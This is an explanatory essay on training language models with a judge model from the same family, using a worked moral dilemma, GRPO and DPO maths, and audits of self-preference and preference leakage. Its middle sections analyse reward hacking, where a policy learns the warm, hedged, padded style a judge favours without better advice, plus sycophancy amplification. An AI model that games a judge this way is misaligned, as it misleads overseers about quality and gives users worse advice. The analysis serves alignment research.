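# How language models learn to please a moral judge from their own model family

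## How a model comes to be trained by a moral judge of its own family

A large language model first learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. That makes it fluent but not yet a good assistant, so developers add a second stage, usually called post-training, in which the model writes answers and receives judgments about which were better. At first these judgments came mainly from people paid to compare answers. Now they often come from another language model, which costs less and can read far more than any team of people.

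The policy is the language model being trained, and the judge is the language model that scores the policy's answers or compares them with one another. Training aims to increase the reward, a number derived from the judge's verdict. The policy and the judge often come from the same developer, and sometimes they are the same model. Moral questions have no agreed answers, so it is hard to tell from the reward alone whether it rose because the policy's moral reasoning improved or because its answers took on the phrasing, length, caveats and moral tone that the judge rates highly.

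### One training step

Suppose a user says that a friend made her promise to keep a secret, then told her he has blacked out twice this month. On Saturday he will drive a neighbour's ten-year-old daughter three hours to a swimming competition. The user has asked him not to drive, but he refused. Should she break her promise and warn the girl's parents?

A policy might produce this long answer:

> This is a deeply difficult situation, and it is clear how much you care about everyone involved. Trust is the foundation of friendship, and a promise is not something to set aside lightly. At the same time, we all have responsibilities towards those who may be vulnerable. Thoughtful people may weigh these values differently. One compassionate path would be to sit down with your friend, share your concern without judgement, and gently encourage him to reconsider. Whatever you decide, approach it with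 honesty, humility and care.

It might also produce this plain one:

> I would warn her parents before Saturday, and tell him first that I was going to. He has already refused your request not to drive, so he will drive if you say nothing. Your promise protects his privacy, but it doesn't oblige you to let a child take a risk her parents know nothing about.

Someone who thinks promises are almost always binding will reject the plain answer, but it does address the case. The long answer recommends a conversation the user has already had and misses the decisive fact, which is the friend's refusal.

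In a training step, the policy produces several answers to the same question. They differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. The judge reads the question and the answers and scores each answer. For example, four answers might score 9, 7, 5 and 3, with the long answer getting the 9 and the plain one the 5. The average is 6. The training program adjusts the policy's internal weights to make the answers above the average more probable and the answers below it less probable. This repeats for thousands of other questions, and the adjustments accumulate.

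*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which turns each score into a training signal by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely, while a penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from a reference version of itself.

In the example, the long answer's value is about +1.34 and the plain one's is about −0.45. In the basic version of the method, every token (a word or a piece of one) in an answer receives that answer's value, so the long answer's remark about trust is reinforced exactly as much as its advice. The value depends only on how the answer is rated relative to the others the policy produced for the same question, so even a bad answer can be reinforced if it is rated higher than the others. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning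 from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this is why practitioners often sample many answers per question with GRPO. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used 64 per question.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in their 2023 paper of the same name. DPO trains a model on pairs of answers in which one has won and the other lost, and it needs no separate reward model. Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, and the change is stronger when the model's implicit ranking had the pair the wrong way round.

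Rafailov's team described DPO as a way to train on human preferences, but the calculation is the same if a language model chooses the preferred response in each pair. The reward is then implicit in the judge's choices.

### A judge in place of an answer key

GRPO was first used in mathematics, where a program can check whether the final answer is right. *DeepSeekMath* describes a reward based on this check. When a learned model supplied the scores instead, the researchers had used the same check to build that model's training data. DeepSeek soon applied GRPO to its general-purpose model V3, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes. Many requests to a general-purpose model have no final number to check.

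The question about Saturday's drive has no answer key. A developer could poll people and use the majority's verdict as the key, but that would assume the majority is right, which is often what is in dispute. Using human raters also creates practical problems. *Claude's Constitution* (2023), in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explained its approach, lists three: raters may have to read disturbing material, they struggle to keep up as answers grow more numerous and complex, and reviewing even a fraction of the output takes time and money that many researchers lack.

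So the developer uses a model as the judge. The model needs a standard, and if nobody can write down the right answers, the developer can at least describe the kind of person whose verdict should count.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained a policy using another model's judgments of harmlessness, based on sixteen principles. The policy wrote two replies to a prompt. The other model, which they called the feedback model, received the conversation, one principle picked at random, and the two replies labelled (A) and (B). The researchers used the probabilities it gave to the two letters as its verdict. They collected 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness this way, mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, and trained a preference model on all of them to score individual replies. That score was the policy's reward, so the feedback model's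 verdicts reached the policy only indirectly.

Under one of the sixteen principles, the judge picks the less harmful reply, the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Anthropic kept this principle in its 2023 list for Claude, alongside a similar one favouring the reply that sounds most like what "a peaceful, ethical, and respectful person" would say, and published a new constitution in January 2026. The harmlessness prompts in *Constitutional AI* were attempts to provoke bad replies, not dilemmas between two defensible courses of action, so the paper is a precedent for the technique but not for its use on contested moral questions. The technique transfers easily to such questions, though. If the judge is instructed to answer as a wise, informed and impartial person would, it becomes a simulated idealized rater.

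In 1952, long before language models, the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed that calling an act right means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can picture them all vividly, has no stake in the outcome, favours nobody out of passion, is consistent, and is otherwise human. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's admission that a plausible account of such an observer will be "a partial description of God".

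Firth considered adding love and compassion to his list but decided against it. In a passage reproduced in Campbell's *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (2018), he grants that these virtues may make someone a better person but doubts that they necessarily make a better judge. He thought that whatever they contribute to judging comes from the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them, which are already on the list. Campbell disagrees and makes benevolence the centre of his own theory. Neither of them includes "polite" and "friendly", the words in Anthropic's principle that fit the long answer about Saturday's drive from beginning to end. Those words describe how a person talks more than how well she judges.

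The word "ethical" raises a different problem. Ben-Moshe points out that an ideal observer theory cannot define its observer as someone who gets moral questions right, because that definition would be circular. A prompt can use the word without this logical problem because it isn't a definition, but the word's meaning then depends on whatever the model's training has associated with ethical people.

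This holds for the whole description, including the part about knowing every fact. Telling a model to answer like an omniscient person adds a sentence to its input but no facts about the friend, the girl or the road. The answer still reflects the underlying model's picture of how such a person would judge. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski raised a similar objection to ideal observer theories, arguing that we can guess at an ideal observer's response only to the extent that we think we approach the observer's standpoint ourselves. Jason Kawall quotes her in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) and replies that we need only predict the observer's reactions reliably, without occupying that standpoint. He says people can do this in ordinary cases by learning the relevant facts, looking out for their own biases, and studying admirable people such as Dorothy Day, who co-founded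 the Catholic Worker movement.

That seems a fair defence of the theory, and it might extend to a model, since a judge could be reliable without being omniscient. But somebody would have to establish that the judge is reliable on the questions at issue, and the developer had no independent check on contested moral questions when it turned to a judge. Kawall also reports Cynthia Stark's remark that Firth never told anyone to imitate the ideal observer when deciding a particular case. Firth was explaining what makes moral claims true. The prompt turns his account into a procedure for deciding cases, which introduces new ways to go wrong.

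### Degrees of kinship

The judge's idea of a wise person comes from its training text and from whatever its developer did to it afterwards. A policy from the same family shares much of that history. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways two models can be related: they can be the same model, one can inherit from the other, or they can belong to the same family, in either the same series or different series. The paper applies them to a model that writes training examples and a model that later judges the student trained on those examples, but the distinctions carry over to a policy and its judge without much change.

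| Degree | What connects policy and judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | One model in both roles, with different prompts | A model that grades its own sampled answers |
| Inheritance | One developed from the other, by further training or by training on its outputs | An assistant and the pretrained model it started from |
| Same series | Sibling models of one generation | GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo |
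| Same developer | Models of one company's line, from different series | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo |

A judge at any of these four degrees counts as a same-family judge. The degree can change during training. If a developer freezes a copy of the policy to serve as judge, the two are the same model only until the policy's first update, and after that the judge is an ancestor. A model can also inherit from another company's model if it is trained on text that model wrote.

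*Constitutional AI* is near the top of the table. The feedback model was typically one of Anthropic's own pretrained models, and the policy had also started as a pretrained model. In a variant where the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, Bai and colleagues used their helpful assistant model instead. The policy had already learned from this judge's writing, because its first round of training used revised answers that the assistant had written.

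Models in a family tend to share an architecture and much of their training data, so Li and colleagues expect their preferences to be correlated. The bias they measured was largest for the same model and smallest for models from different series. Belonging to the same family is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it, since two related models might both rate an answer highly because it is good.

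### Style, substance and reward hacking

The value of the agreement depends on what the judge is responding to. Li and colleagues name style, format and wording as features that can appeal to a related judge without making an answer better. A rough way to separate these from substance is to rewrite the answer in other words and another layout, then check whether the facts, reasons and recommendation are still there. Whatever changed was style. Rewritten this way, the long answer above is reduced to "this is hard, so talk to him kindly". The plain answer would still contain the advice to warn the parents, and the same reasons for it, if it were given headings and a warm opening.

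Caveats are hard to classify because some add substance and others don't. "Thoughtful people may weigh these values differently" would fit under almost any moral question, and the user loses nothing if it is cut. But suppose the plain answer continued: "I am less sure whether you should also report him to the licensing authority. That could cost him his job, and it reaches well beyond Saturday." This is also hedging, but it identifies a real moral uncertainty and gives the considerations on each side. Without it, the answer would sound more certain than its reasons justify. Counting words such as "may" and "perhaps" can't distinguish this kind of caveat from the first. Length is ambiguous too, since an answer that weighs one more relevant reason usually needs another sentence.

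Reward hacking means raising the reward without raising the quality the reward was meant to measure. If the judge gave the long answer a 9 because of its tone, and the policy then moved towards that tone on other questions, the average reward would rise while users got no better advice. Bai and colleagues used a related term, "Goodharting", for what they saw in models they had trained too long. The term refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

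A policy can hack its reward without intending to deceive the judge or even representing it internally. GRPO and DPO raise the probability of whatever scored higher, regardless of why the policy produced it. The policy may have produced a few warm, heavily qualified answers by chance, and those scored well. Reward hacking doesn't require bad answers either. A judge can reward an answer for its tone when the advice is also right. The policy then learns the tone along with the advice, and the problem appears only on a later question, when an answer with the same tone gives the wrong advice.

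## Theory: why training shifts a policy toward the style its judge prefers

A policy can learn both a tone and good advice from the same score. How quickly it learns each depends on what goes into the score and on how the training method turns scores into probabilities.

### Splitting the score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

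score = true quality + bias + noise

True quality is whatever the developer meant to reward. The bias term covers every other feature of the answer that consistently raises or lowers the score, such as length or flattery. Noise averages out over thousands of questions. Wang and colleagues count a run as reward hacking when the average bias term rises while average quality stays flat or falls. Under that definition, a run in which both rise isn't hacking, even if style accounts for most of the gain in score.

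Separating true quality from bias doesn't require moral questions to have right answers. It requires only a standard for what makes an answer good, which the developer chooses. For example, a developer could add a warm opening to the plain answer about Saturday's drive without changing the advice. If the standard gives the opening no value, the two versions are equally good, so a consistent gap between their scores is bias, however good the advice is. If the standard counts warmth as helping a worried user, part of that gap is quality.

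### The policy that training aims for

The reference version in GRPO's penalty is often the policy that training started from. In the standard mathematical form, training then maximizes

average reward − λ × divergence from the starting policy

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence: the logarithm of an answer's new probability divided by its old one, averaged over the answers the new policy writes. The number λ sets the price of moving. For each question, exactly one policy achieves the maximum:

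new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/λ)

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor", and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. This policy is the best one because substituting its formula into the goal and rearranging gives a constant minus λ times the divergence between whatever policy one tries and this one. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are identical.

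Suppose the starting policy gives the long, warm answer and the plain answer equal probability, the warm one earns 1 more point of reward, and λ is 1. The odds of the warm answer rise by a factor of e, about 2.72, so the split becomes 73% to 27%. Halving λ makes the split 88% to 12%. The formula uses only the total reward, so a point earned for tone shifts the policy as much as a point earned for good judgment. DPO starts from the same formula, and the argument applies to it too.

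### How fast each feature grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the version of post-training in which people supply the comparisons.) Their result holds for any measurable feature of an answer.

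Call 1/λ the pressure, and raise it by a tiny amount ε. The formula then multiplies each answer's probability by about 1 + ε × (its reward − the average reward). Now take a feature such as the number of caveats. Its average changes by ε times the average of caveats × (reward − average reward), and that second average is, by definition, the covariance between caveats and reward. So, over the answers the policy writes at a given pressure,

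growth rate of a feature = covariance of the feature with the reward

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training can therefore make caveats more common even if they have no effect on the judge's scores. If answers with more caveats also tend to give better advice, the advice raises their scores, and training makes both the advice and the caveats more common.

Consider a judge that weights quality q more than style s, with reward q + 0.8s. One policy's answers to the same question may still vary more in style than in quality, so let the standard deviation be 0.5 for quality and 1 for style. If both are normally distributed, the growth rates stay constant as the pressure rises, which makes the changes at 1/λ = 1 easy to calculate.

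| Correlation between quality and style | Change in quality | Change in style | Style's part of the reward gain | Total reward gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.80 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| −0.7 | −0.03 | +0.45 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| +0.5 | +0.45 | +1.05 | 0.84 | 1.29 |

With no correlation, quality grows by its variance, 0.5² = 0.25. Style grows by 0.8, which adds 0.64 to the reward because the judge weights style at 0.8. Style therefore supplies 72% of the gain, even though the judge weights quality more heavily. Predicting where a gain will come from requires knowing both the judge's weights and how much the policy's answers vary.

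The correlation could be negative if answers that commit to a recommendation tend to sound less gentle. In this example, quality falls whenever the correlation is below −0.625. At −0.7, quality falls slightly while the reward still rises by a third of a point.

For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, Shapira and colleagues' formula includes the factor p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting policy's answers with that feature. The factor is 0.25 when half the answers open with a remark about how hard the situation is, and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does. It is 0 for a phrase the starting policy never writes, so training can't make that phrase more common, however highly the judge would score it.

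But as optimisation pressure increases (smaller λ), the weight exp(reward/λ) favours the highest scores more heavily, so a few warm answers with very high scores can make warmth spread even if warm answers score lower on average.

### Choices between pairs

When a preference model learns its scores from a judge's choices, as in *Constitutional AI*, the direction of the shift depends on a number that Shapira and colleagues define. It is the log-odds that the judge picks the warm answer, averaged over every pairing of a warm answer with a plain one. If the preference model can reproduce the judge's choices, warm answers get the higher average reward exactly when this number is positive.

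A style can win most of its comparisons and still have negative average log-odds. Suppose a judge compares one plain answer with ten warm ones. It prefers each of nine warm answers to the plain one 60% of the time, but prefers the tenth, which is gushing, only 1% of the time. The average log-odds for the warm answers are about −0.09, so their average learned reward is lower than the plain answer's, even though the judge favored nine of the ten. An audit that reports only how often a judge prefers some style can therefore get the direction of training pressure wrong.

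Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the people who compare answers, and they take this as support for feedback from models or written rules. That seems too optimistic here, because the covariance result doesn't depend on who produced the reward. A model judge may lack human raters' preference for being agreed with, unless it learned it in training, but it has biases of its own, and the policy will learn those.

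### Testing the covariance result

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the theory correctly predicts the direction of the shift. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the error and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models, which are trained to score replies, rated the endorsing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several replies from an ordinary assistant model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more, agreement with the user's error rose on the questions where the endorsing replies had scored higher on average and fell on the others.

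This supports the prediction about direction, though picking the best of several replies doesn't change the policy's weights. Actual training doesn't always lead to hacking, since Wang and colleagues planted biases in a judge and found no hacking in two of their eight settings.

The formula also predicts individual training steps poorly. A closely related result predicts how the spread of a policy's probabilities should change with each update. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared that prediction with measurements from training and found a weak correlation. The paper suggests that this may be because the derivation assumes a different optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights) from the one used in practice.

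### What kinship adds

The argument so far applies to a judge from any developer. When the judge comes from the policy's own family, familiarity is another possible source of the bias term. Every language model assigns probabilities to text, and it assigns the highest probabilities to the kind of text it would write itself. If a judge scores such text higher, a related policy starts training with an advantage.

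Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, worked out the consequences of a reward that contains the logarithm of an answer's probability under the starting policy. They were explaining why post-training makes models repetitive, and they had human raters in mind, but the algebra also fits a same-family judge. Let the score be quality plus c times the log-probability the judge assigns to the text. If the judge and the starting policy assign the same probabilities, the optimum becomes

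new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + c/λ) × exp(quality/λ)

Raising probabilities to a power above 1, then rescaling them to sum to 1, shifts probability from unlikely answers to likely ones. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this kind of change sharpening.

Suppose a policy uses two equally good phrasings of the same advice 60% and 40% of the time. With c/λ = 2, the exponent is 3, and cubing the two probabilities gives 0.216 and 0.064, which normalize to 77% and 23%. The split shifts only because the judge scores the more familiar phrasing higher. If the developer then repeats the process with the trained policy as both the judge and the starting point, the split becomes 97% to 3%.

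An unrelated judge with the same weakness would also distort the policy's style, but towards the judge's own habits. Suppose it assigns these phrasings 40% and 60%. At the same c/λ, the policy also ends at 40% and 60%, which reverses its original preference. A developer would see the policy start to write differently, whereas the related judge's effect is easier to overlook because it only strengthens the policy's existing style.

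A policy's habits persist to some extent even when the judge doesn't reward familiarity. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) gives a formula for the case of two responses, in which each response's new probability is proportional to its old probability times the probability that the reward model assigns it. If the policy starts with 99% on one response and 1% on the other, and the reward model assigns 60% to the rarer one, training raises that response only to about 1.5%. The familiarity term makes the policy's habits grow stronger instead of just persisting.

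### What the sharpening argument assumes

The argument's first assumption is that judges reward familiar text. For human raters, Zhang and colleagues estimated this effect from 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had marked as equally correct. The weight on log-probability was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. For model judges, the evidence is divided. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most of them scored predictable text higher regardless of who wrote it, while *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no substantial role for familiarity in self-preference.

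The second assumption is that the judge and the policy share a distribution. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Judges Matters* for four families of openly available models. Judges assigned text from their own family an average log-probability of −0.69 per token, against −1.38 for text from other families, so they found each token from their own family about twice as probable on average. The study measured only the first 400 characters of each answer. Its results show that models in the same family have similar distributions, but the formula assumes identical ones.

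The theory also assumes that the similarity between policy and judge persists when their prompts differ. The policy is prompted to reply to a user and the judge to evaluate that reply, and a model's probabilities depend on its entire input. Awuni and colleagues found that judges supported answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more than other judges supported those answers. With a neutral system prompt instead of the usual one, the difference was 6.3 points. That is reassuring, but a simulated idealized rater is a harder case because its prompt is meant to make the model judge differently from usual. The audit didn't include such a prompt.

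Which answers a judge favours depends partly on how it treats length. A text's total log-probability falls with every token, so a judge that rewarded the total would favour short answers. Averaging over tokens removes that penalty but can favour longer answers. If an answer of 100 tokens averages −1 per token, appending 50 tokens of stock caveats that average −0.2 lowers the total from −100 to −110 but raises the average from −1 to −0.73. A judge that responds to average familiarity would therefore reward formulaic padding.

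Averaging also weakens the sharpening of any single phrase. If all answers are T tokens long, the exponent shrinks from 1 + c/λ to 1 + c/(λT). At 200 tokens and c/λ = 2, the 60/40 split moves only to 60.1/39.9. Zhang and colleagues based their estimates on log-probability per token, but their formula uses total log-probability, so one can't simply substitute 0.57 for c.

A style that runs through the whole answer still has a noticeable effect. If warm answers average 0.2 higher in log-probability per token than plain ones, training moves an even split to about 60/40 in favor of warm answers at the same c/λ. *No Free Lunch* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding a policy's own average log-probability narrows its range of answers with each update. So a version of the argument still holds under averaging, and it applies more to a habitual way of writing than to individual phrases.

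### Why quality can rise as well

The theory predicts which way a judge's bias pushes the policy, but not whether the policy's moral advice gets better or worse. In the worked example, quality rose by 0.25 when it was uncorrelated with style, as much as under an unbiased judge with the same λ. With a correlation of +0.5, it rose by 0.45, more than under the unbiased judge, because the style the biased judge rewarded tended to accompany good answers.

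Sharpening can help in the same way. According to *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, earlier successes with self-training suggest that the answers a model rates highest are often its better ones, though it doesn't reliably produce them without further training. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) examined rewards based only on a policy's own confidence or on agreement among its answers, using tasks with checkable solutions. Performance rose at first and later collapsed, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. Training helped when the policy's initial confidence matched correctness and failed badly when it didn't.

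He and colleagues could compare confidence with correctness because their problems had known solutions. For the question about Saturday's drive, a developer would need to know whether the phrasing the policy already favours tends to come with better advice. The judge's scores can't be used to check this, because the bias enters through them.

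## Audits of judges that favour text from their own family

Researchers can look for a judge's bias toward its own family without training a policy, because the bias may show up when other judges score the same text. They collect answers from known models, have several judges score them, and check whether each judge rates its own answers, or those of related models, higher than the other judges do.

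### Preference leakage

Li and colleagues used this approach to study preference leakage, their term for a judge's tendency to favour a model that learned from text written by the judge or a related model. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. They used two students, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, in versions that had only been pretrained, so that no other assistant's style would interfere. The students answered questions from two public test sets, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models compared those answers two at a time.

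On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons. Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in only 36.8%, and so its own in 63.2%. The preference leakage score takes each judge's win rate for its own student and measures how far it exceeds the two judges' average for that student:

GPT-4o's student: (55.1 − 45.95) / 45.95 = 19.9%

Gemini's student: (63.2 − 54.05) / 54.05 = 16.9%

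score = average of the two = 18.4%

This doesn't mean that 18.4% of the verdicts were wrong. The score also doesn't show which judge is responsible, since it would be the same if GPT-4o were fair and Gemini's bias accounted for the whole gap. To find out, Li and colleagues asked three people to compare the answers to 100 of the questions. Gemini favoured its own students the most, and LLaMA favoured its own the least, relative to the majority verdicts of those three people.

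The researchers then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data. To limit costs, they tested only Mistral students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pairing.

| Who wrote the student's training data | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same instructions it had learned from | 17.8% | 20.7% | 19.3% |
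| A student of the judge, answering different instructions | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| A model from another series of the judge's family | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

Kinship may not explain the whole decline, because the last row also uses older, weaker judges (GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro), which may respond less to any feature of an answer. Close kinship also doesn't guarantee leakage. When GPT-4o and LLaMA judged each other's students, the score was −0.1% for Mistral and 1.7% for Qwen, even though each judge had written its own student's training data.

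Leakage was smallest on mathematics and larger on questions with more than one good answer, such as writing tasks. It was also larger when the judge's stated reasons concerned fairness and responsibility than when they concerned completeness. This suggests that leakage may be a problem on moral questions, where a judge will cite fairness and responsibility much more often.

Audits that don't involve a student model give mixed results. The 6.7-point family gap that Awuni and colleagues found came from judges that never scored their own answers, so it can't be a preference for their own text. In a similar comparison, *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that Gemma and LLaMA judges favoured their smaller relatives by 3.8 and 2.6 points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its relative than the other judges were. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*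 (2026) used human ratings to control for real differences in quality and found no family effect distinguishable from chance. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text and found a positive preference in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

*CAREBench* (2026) comes closest to testing ethical judgment. Claude, Gemini and GPT models judged whether answers bearing on child safety were acceptable. Judges were modestly less likely to call their own family's answers unacceptable, after adjustment for each judge's strictness and each answering model's failure rate. Claude Opus 4.6 was both a judge and an answering model, so some of this leniency may be towards its own text. The effect varies in size and even direction, so a developer would have to measure it for the particular judge and policy.

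### Recognition, familiarity and style

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng argued in 2024 that judges favour their own text partly because they recognise it. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this on cases where the judge's own answer was wrong and a competitor's was right. Whether a judge labelled an answer as its own correlated at 0.63 with whether it preferred that answer.

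Recognition explains less of a judge's bias when the text comes from a related model rather than the judge itself. When Li and colleagues asked the judges which answers came from their students, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, about as good as guessing or worse. A small text classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so their text carried clear traces of its origin. A judge might respond to these traces without being able to identify the author. The models' names seem to matter little. Hiding them removed only about 8% of the bias in a medical audit, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026).

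The sharpening argument assumes that judges reward familiar text. This could lead a judge to favour text from other models in its family even without recognising it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* found that judges favoured predictable text more strongly than human raters did.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of style by having another model rewrite the answers while keeping their meaning. For the GPT and Gemini pairing, neutralizing tone and rhythm cut the leakage score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralizing the layout cut it to 9.8%. For LLaMA and Gemini, the same changes cut it only from 18.8% to about 14.5%. Substituting synonyms and reordering phrases had less effect in both pairings. This suggests that tone and layout account for much of the bias, though a good deal of it remained after each rewrite.

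### When the judge's answer is better

The most serious objection to audits of self-preference is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. A strong model comparing its answers with a weak model's should usually choose its own.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, tried to remove this effect with what they call the DBG score. They suppose that a judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), where δ is the difference in quality, b is the bias, and σ converts the sum into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The score is the difference, averaged over many questions:

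DBG = judge's win rate for its own answers − gold win rate for those answers

The gold win rate is a proxy for the win rate an unbiased judge would give. It comes from the combined votes of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which belongs to a family under test.

Comparing judges with the gold judges can reverse the impression given by comparing them only with each other. The gold judges gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answers 54.5% of wins over Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's. Qwen gave its own answers 52.3%, and Llama split the wins evenly, so Qwen's DBG score was −2.2 points and Llama's was +4.5. Without the gold judges' figure, Qwen would look like the biased one.

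In a small check, the gold judgments agreed with human annotators on 74% of the comparisons. Many of the disagreements cancelled out, so the overall gold and human win rates differed by at most three points for each pair of models. But if the gold judges and the audited judge all favour the same warm, qualified style, that shared bias also cancels out and won't show up in the score.

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in a common style, and removed it from the gold panel for this test. When Llama-3.1-8B judged its answers against those of its 70B sibling, its self-preference score fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points after the answers were rewritten in an "attractive" style. The researchers take this as evidence that a uniform style reduces self-preference, but the whole fall came from the gold panel, whose win rate for the 8B model's answers rose from 30.8%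 to 42.6%. The 8B model gave itself 49.5% of wins before the rewriting and 49.8% after. It may have split its votes almost evenly both times because it couldn't tell the answers apart.

Their experiment on training data is more relevant to kinship. They trained the pretrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same collection of conversations. Llama's score fell from 10.5 to 2.1 points and Qwen's from 2.1 to 1.1. Shared post-training seems to make two models' answers and preferences more similar even when the models come from different companies. A policy and a judge from the same developer may have far more post-training in common.

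### Justified and harmful self-preference

On questions with known answers, researchers can check whether a judge was right to prefer its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) did this for eleven judges on mathematics, factual questions and programming. Each judge compared its answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders to reduce the effect of position. The analysis used the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct. A judge's choice of its own answer is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful otherwise.

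Most self-preference in strong models was legitimate. On the mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer from such a pair, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was correct, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures are possible because a strong model's own answer is seldom wrong. For example, if a judge has the correct answer in 96 of 100 pairs and always chooses it, and also chooses its own answer in 86% of the other four, it chooses its own about 99 times and is right in about 97% of those choices.

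This also explains why larger models look less biased in *Beyond the Surface* but more biased here. The DBG score averages over all comparisons, while the harmful rate covers only those in which the judge's own answer was wrong, and larger models are wrong less often. Having judges write out their reasoning before the verdict lowered the harmful rate.

The harmful rate can overstate self-preference. A judge that can't solve a problem may also be unable to tell which of two solutions is right, and will then pick its own wrong answer fairly often by accident. To control for this, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how often the judge chose it. Across reruns of four earlier studies, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control.

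The control accounted for about 99% of the effect on mathematics, but a smaller share on less clear-cut tasks: 79% on general instructions and 68% on questions testing truthfulness. For those two, the researchers relied on other models to decide which answer was worse. So the early studies probably overstated self-preference, most of all where answers are easiest to check. When the substitute answer comes from another model in the judge's family, the control understates family bias, because subtracting the judge's preference for that answer removes part of the bias.

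### Moral questions have no such check

All of these calculations require knowing which answer is worse. Suppose a judge favours its relative's advice to warn the girl's parents before Saturday's drive over another answer that advises keeping the promise. The preference may come from the familiar phrasing or from a view about promises that the two models share. Even if it comes from a shared view, nobody can classify it as legitimate or harmful without first settling whether the promise should be broken. A panel of other models or people can show that the judge's preference is unusual, but the panel, rather than the judge, may be mistaken.

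Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that their findings should still apply to subjective tasks, because the causes lie in the model and many such tasks contain checkable parts. This is partly right, since anyone can check whether an answer takes account of the friend's insistence on driving. But two answers may get every such fact right and still differ on how much a promise matters.

Another way to audit a judge is to hide who wrote each answer and see whether the preference disappears. Mahbub and Feng tried this on multiple-choice questions about long passages, where each model gave a choice and a reason. They replaced two words in the judge's own reason with synonyms. When the judge's own answer was wrong and the competitor's was correct, the judge then chose the correct answer more often, by 3 to 7 percentage points for four of the judges. Human annotators found no difference in quality between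 the original and altered versions, and the judges' choices changed less when the altered answer was another model's.

Disguising the competitor's answer more thoroughly, by having the judge paraphrase it in its own style, instead increased the judge's harmful self-preference. With the differences in style gone, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, an effect Mahbub and Feng call "shared belief". In another test, they swapped the explanations, so that the competitor's correct choice came with the judge's own explanation. The three strongest judges became more likely to pick that choice, which shows that style had mattered to them as well.

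When a judge and the model it grades share a false belief about a reading question, auditors can use an answer key to find the error. Moral questions have no such key. Rewording the answers can remove some of the advantage of a familiar style, but any preference that remains could be either bias or a sound moral view that the two models share.

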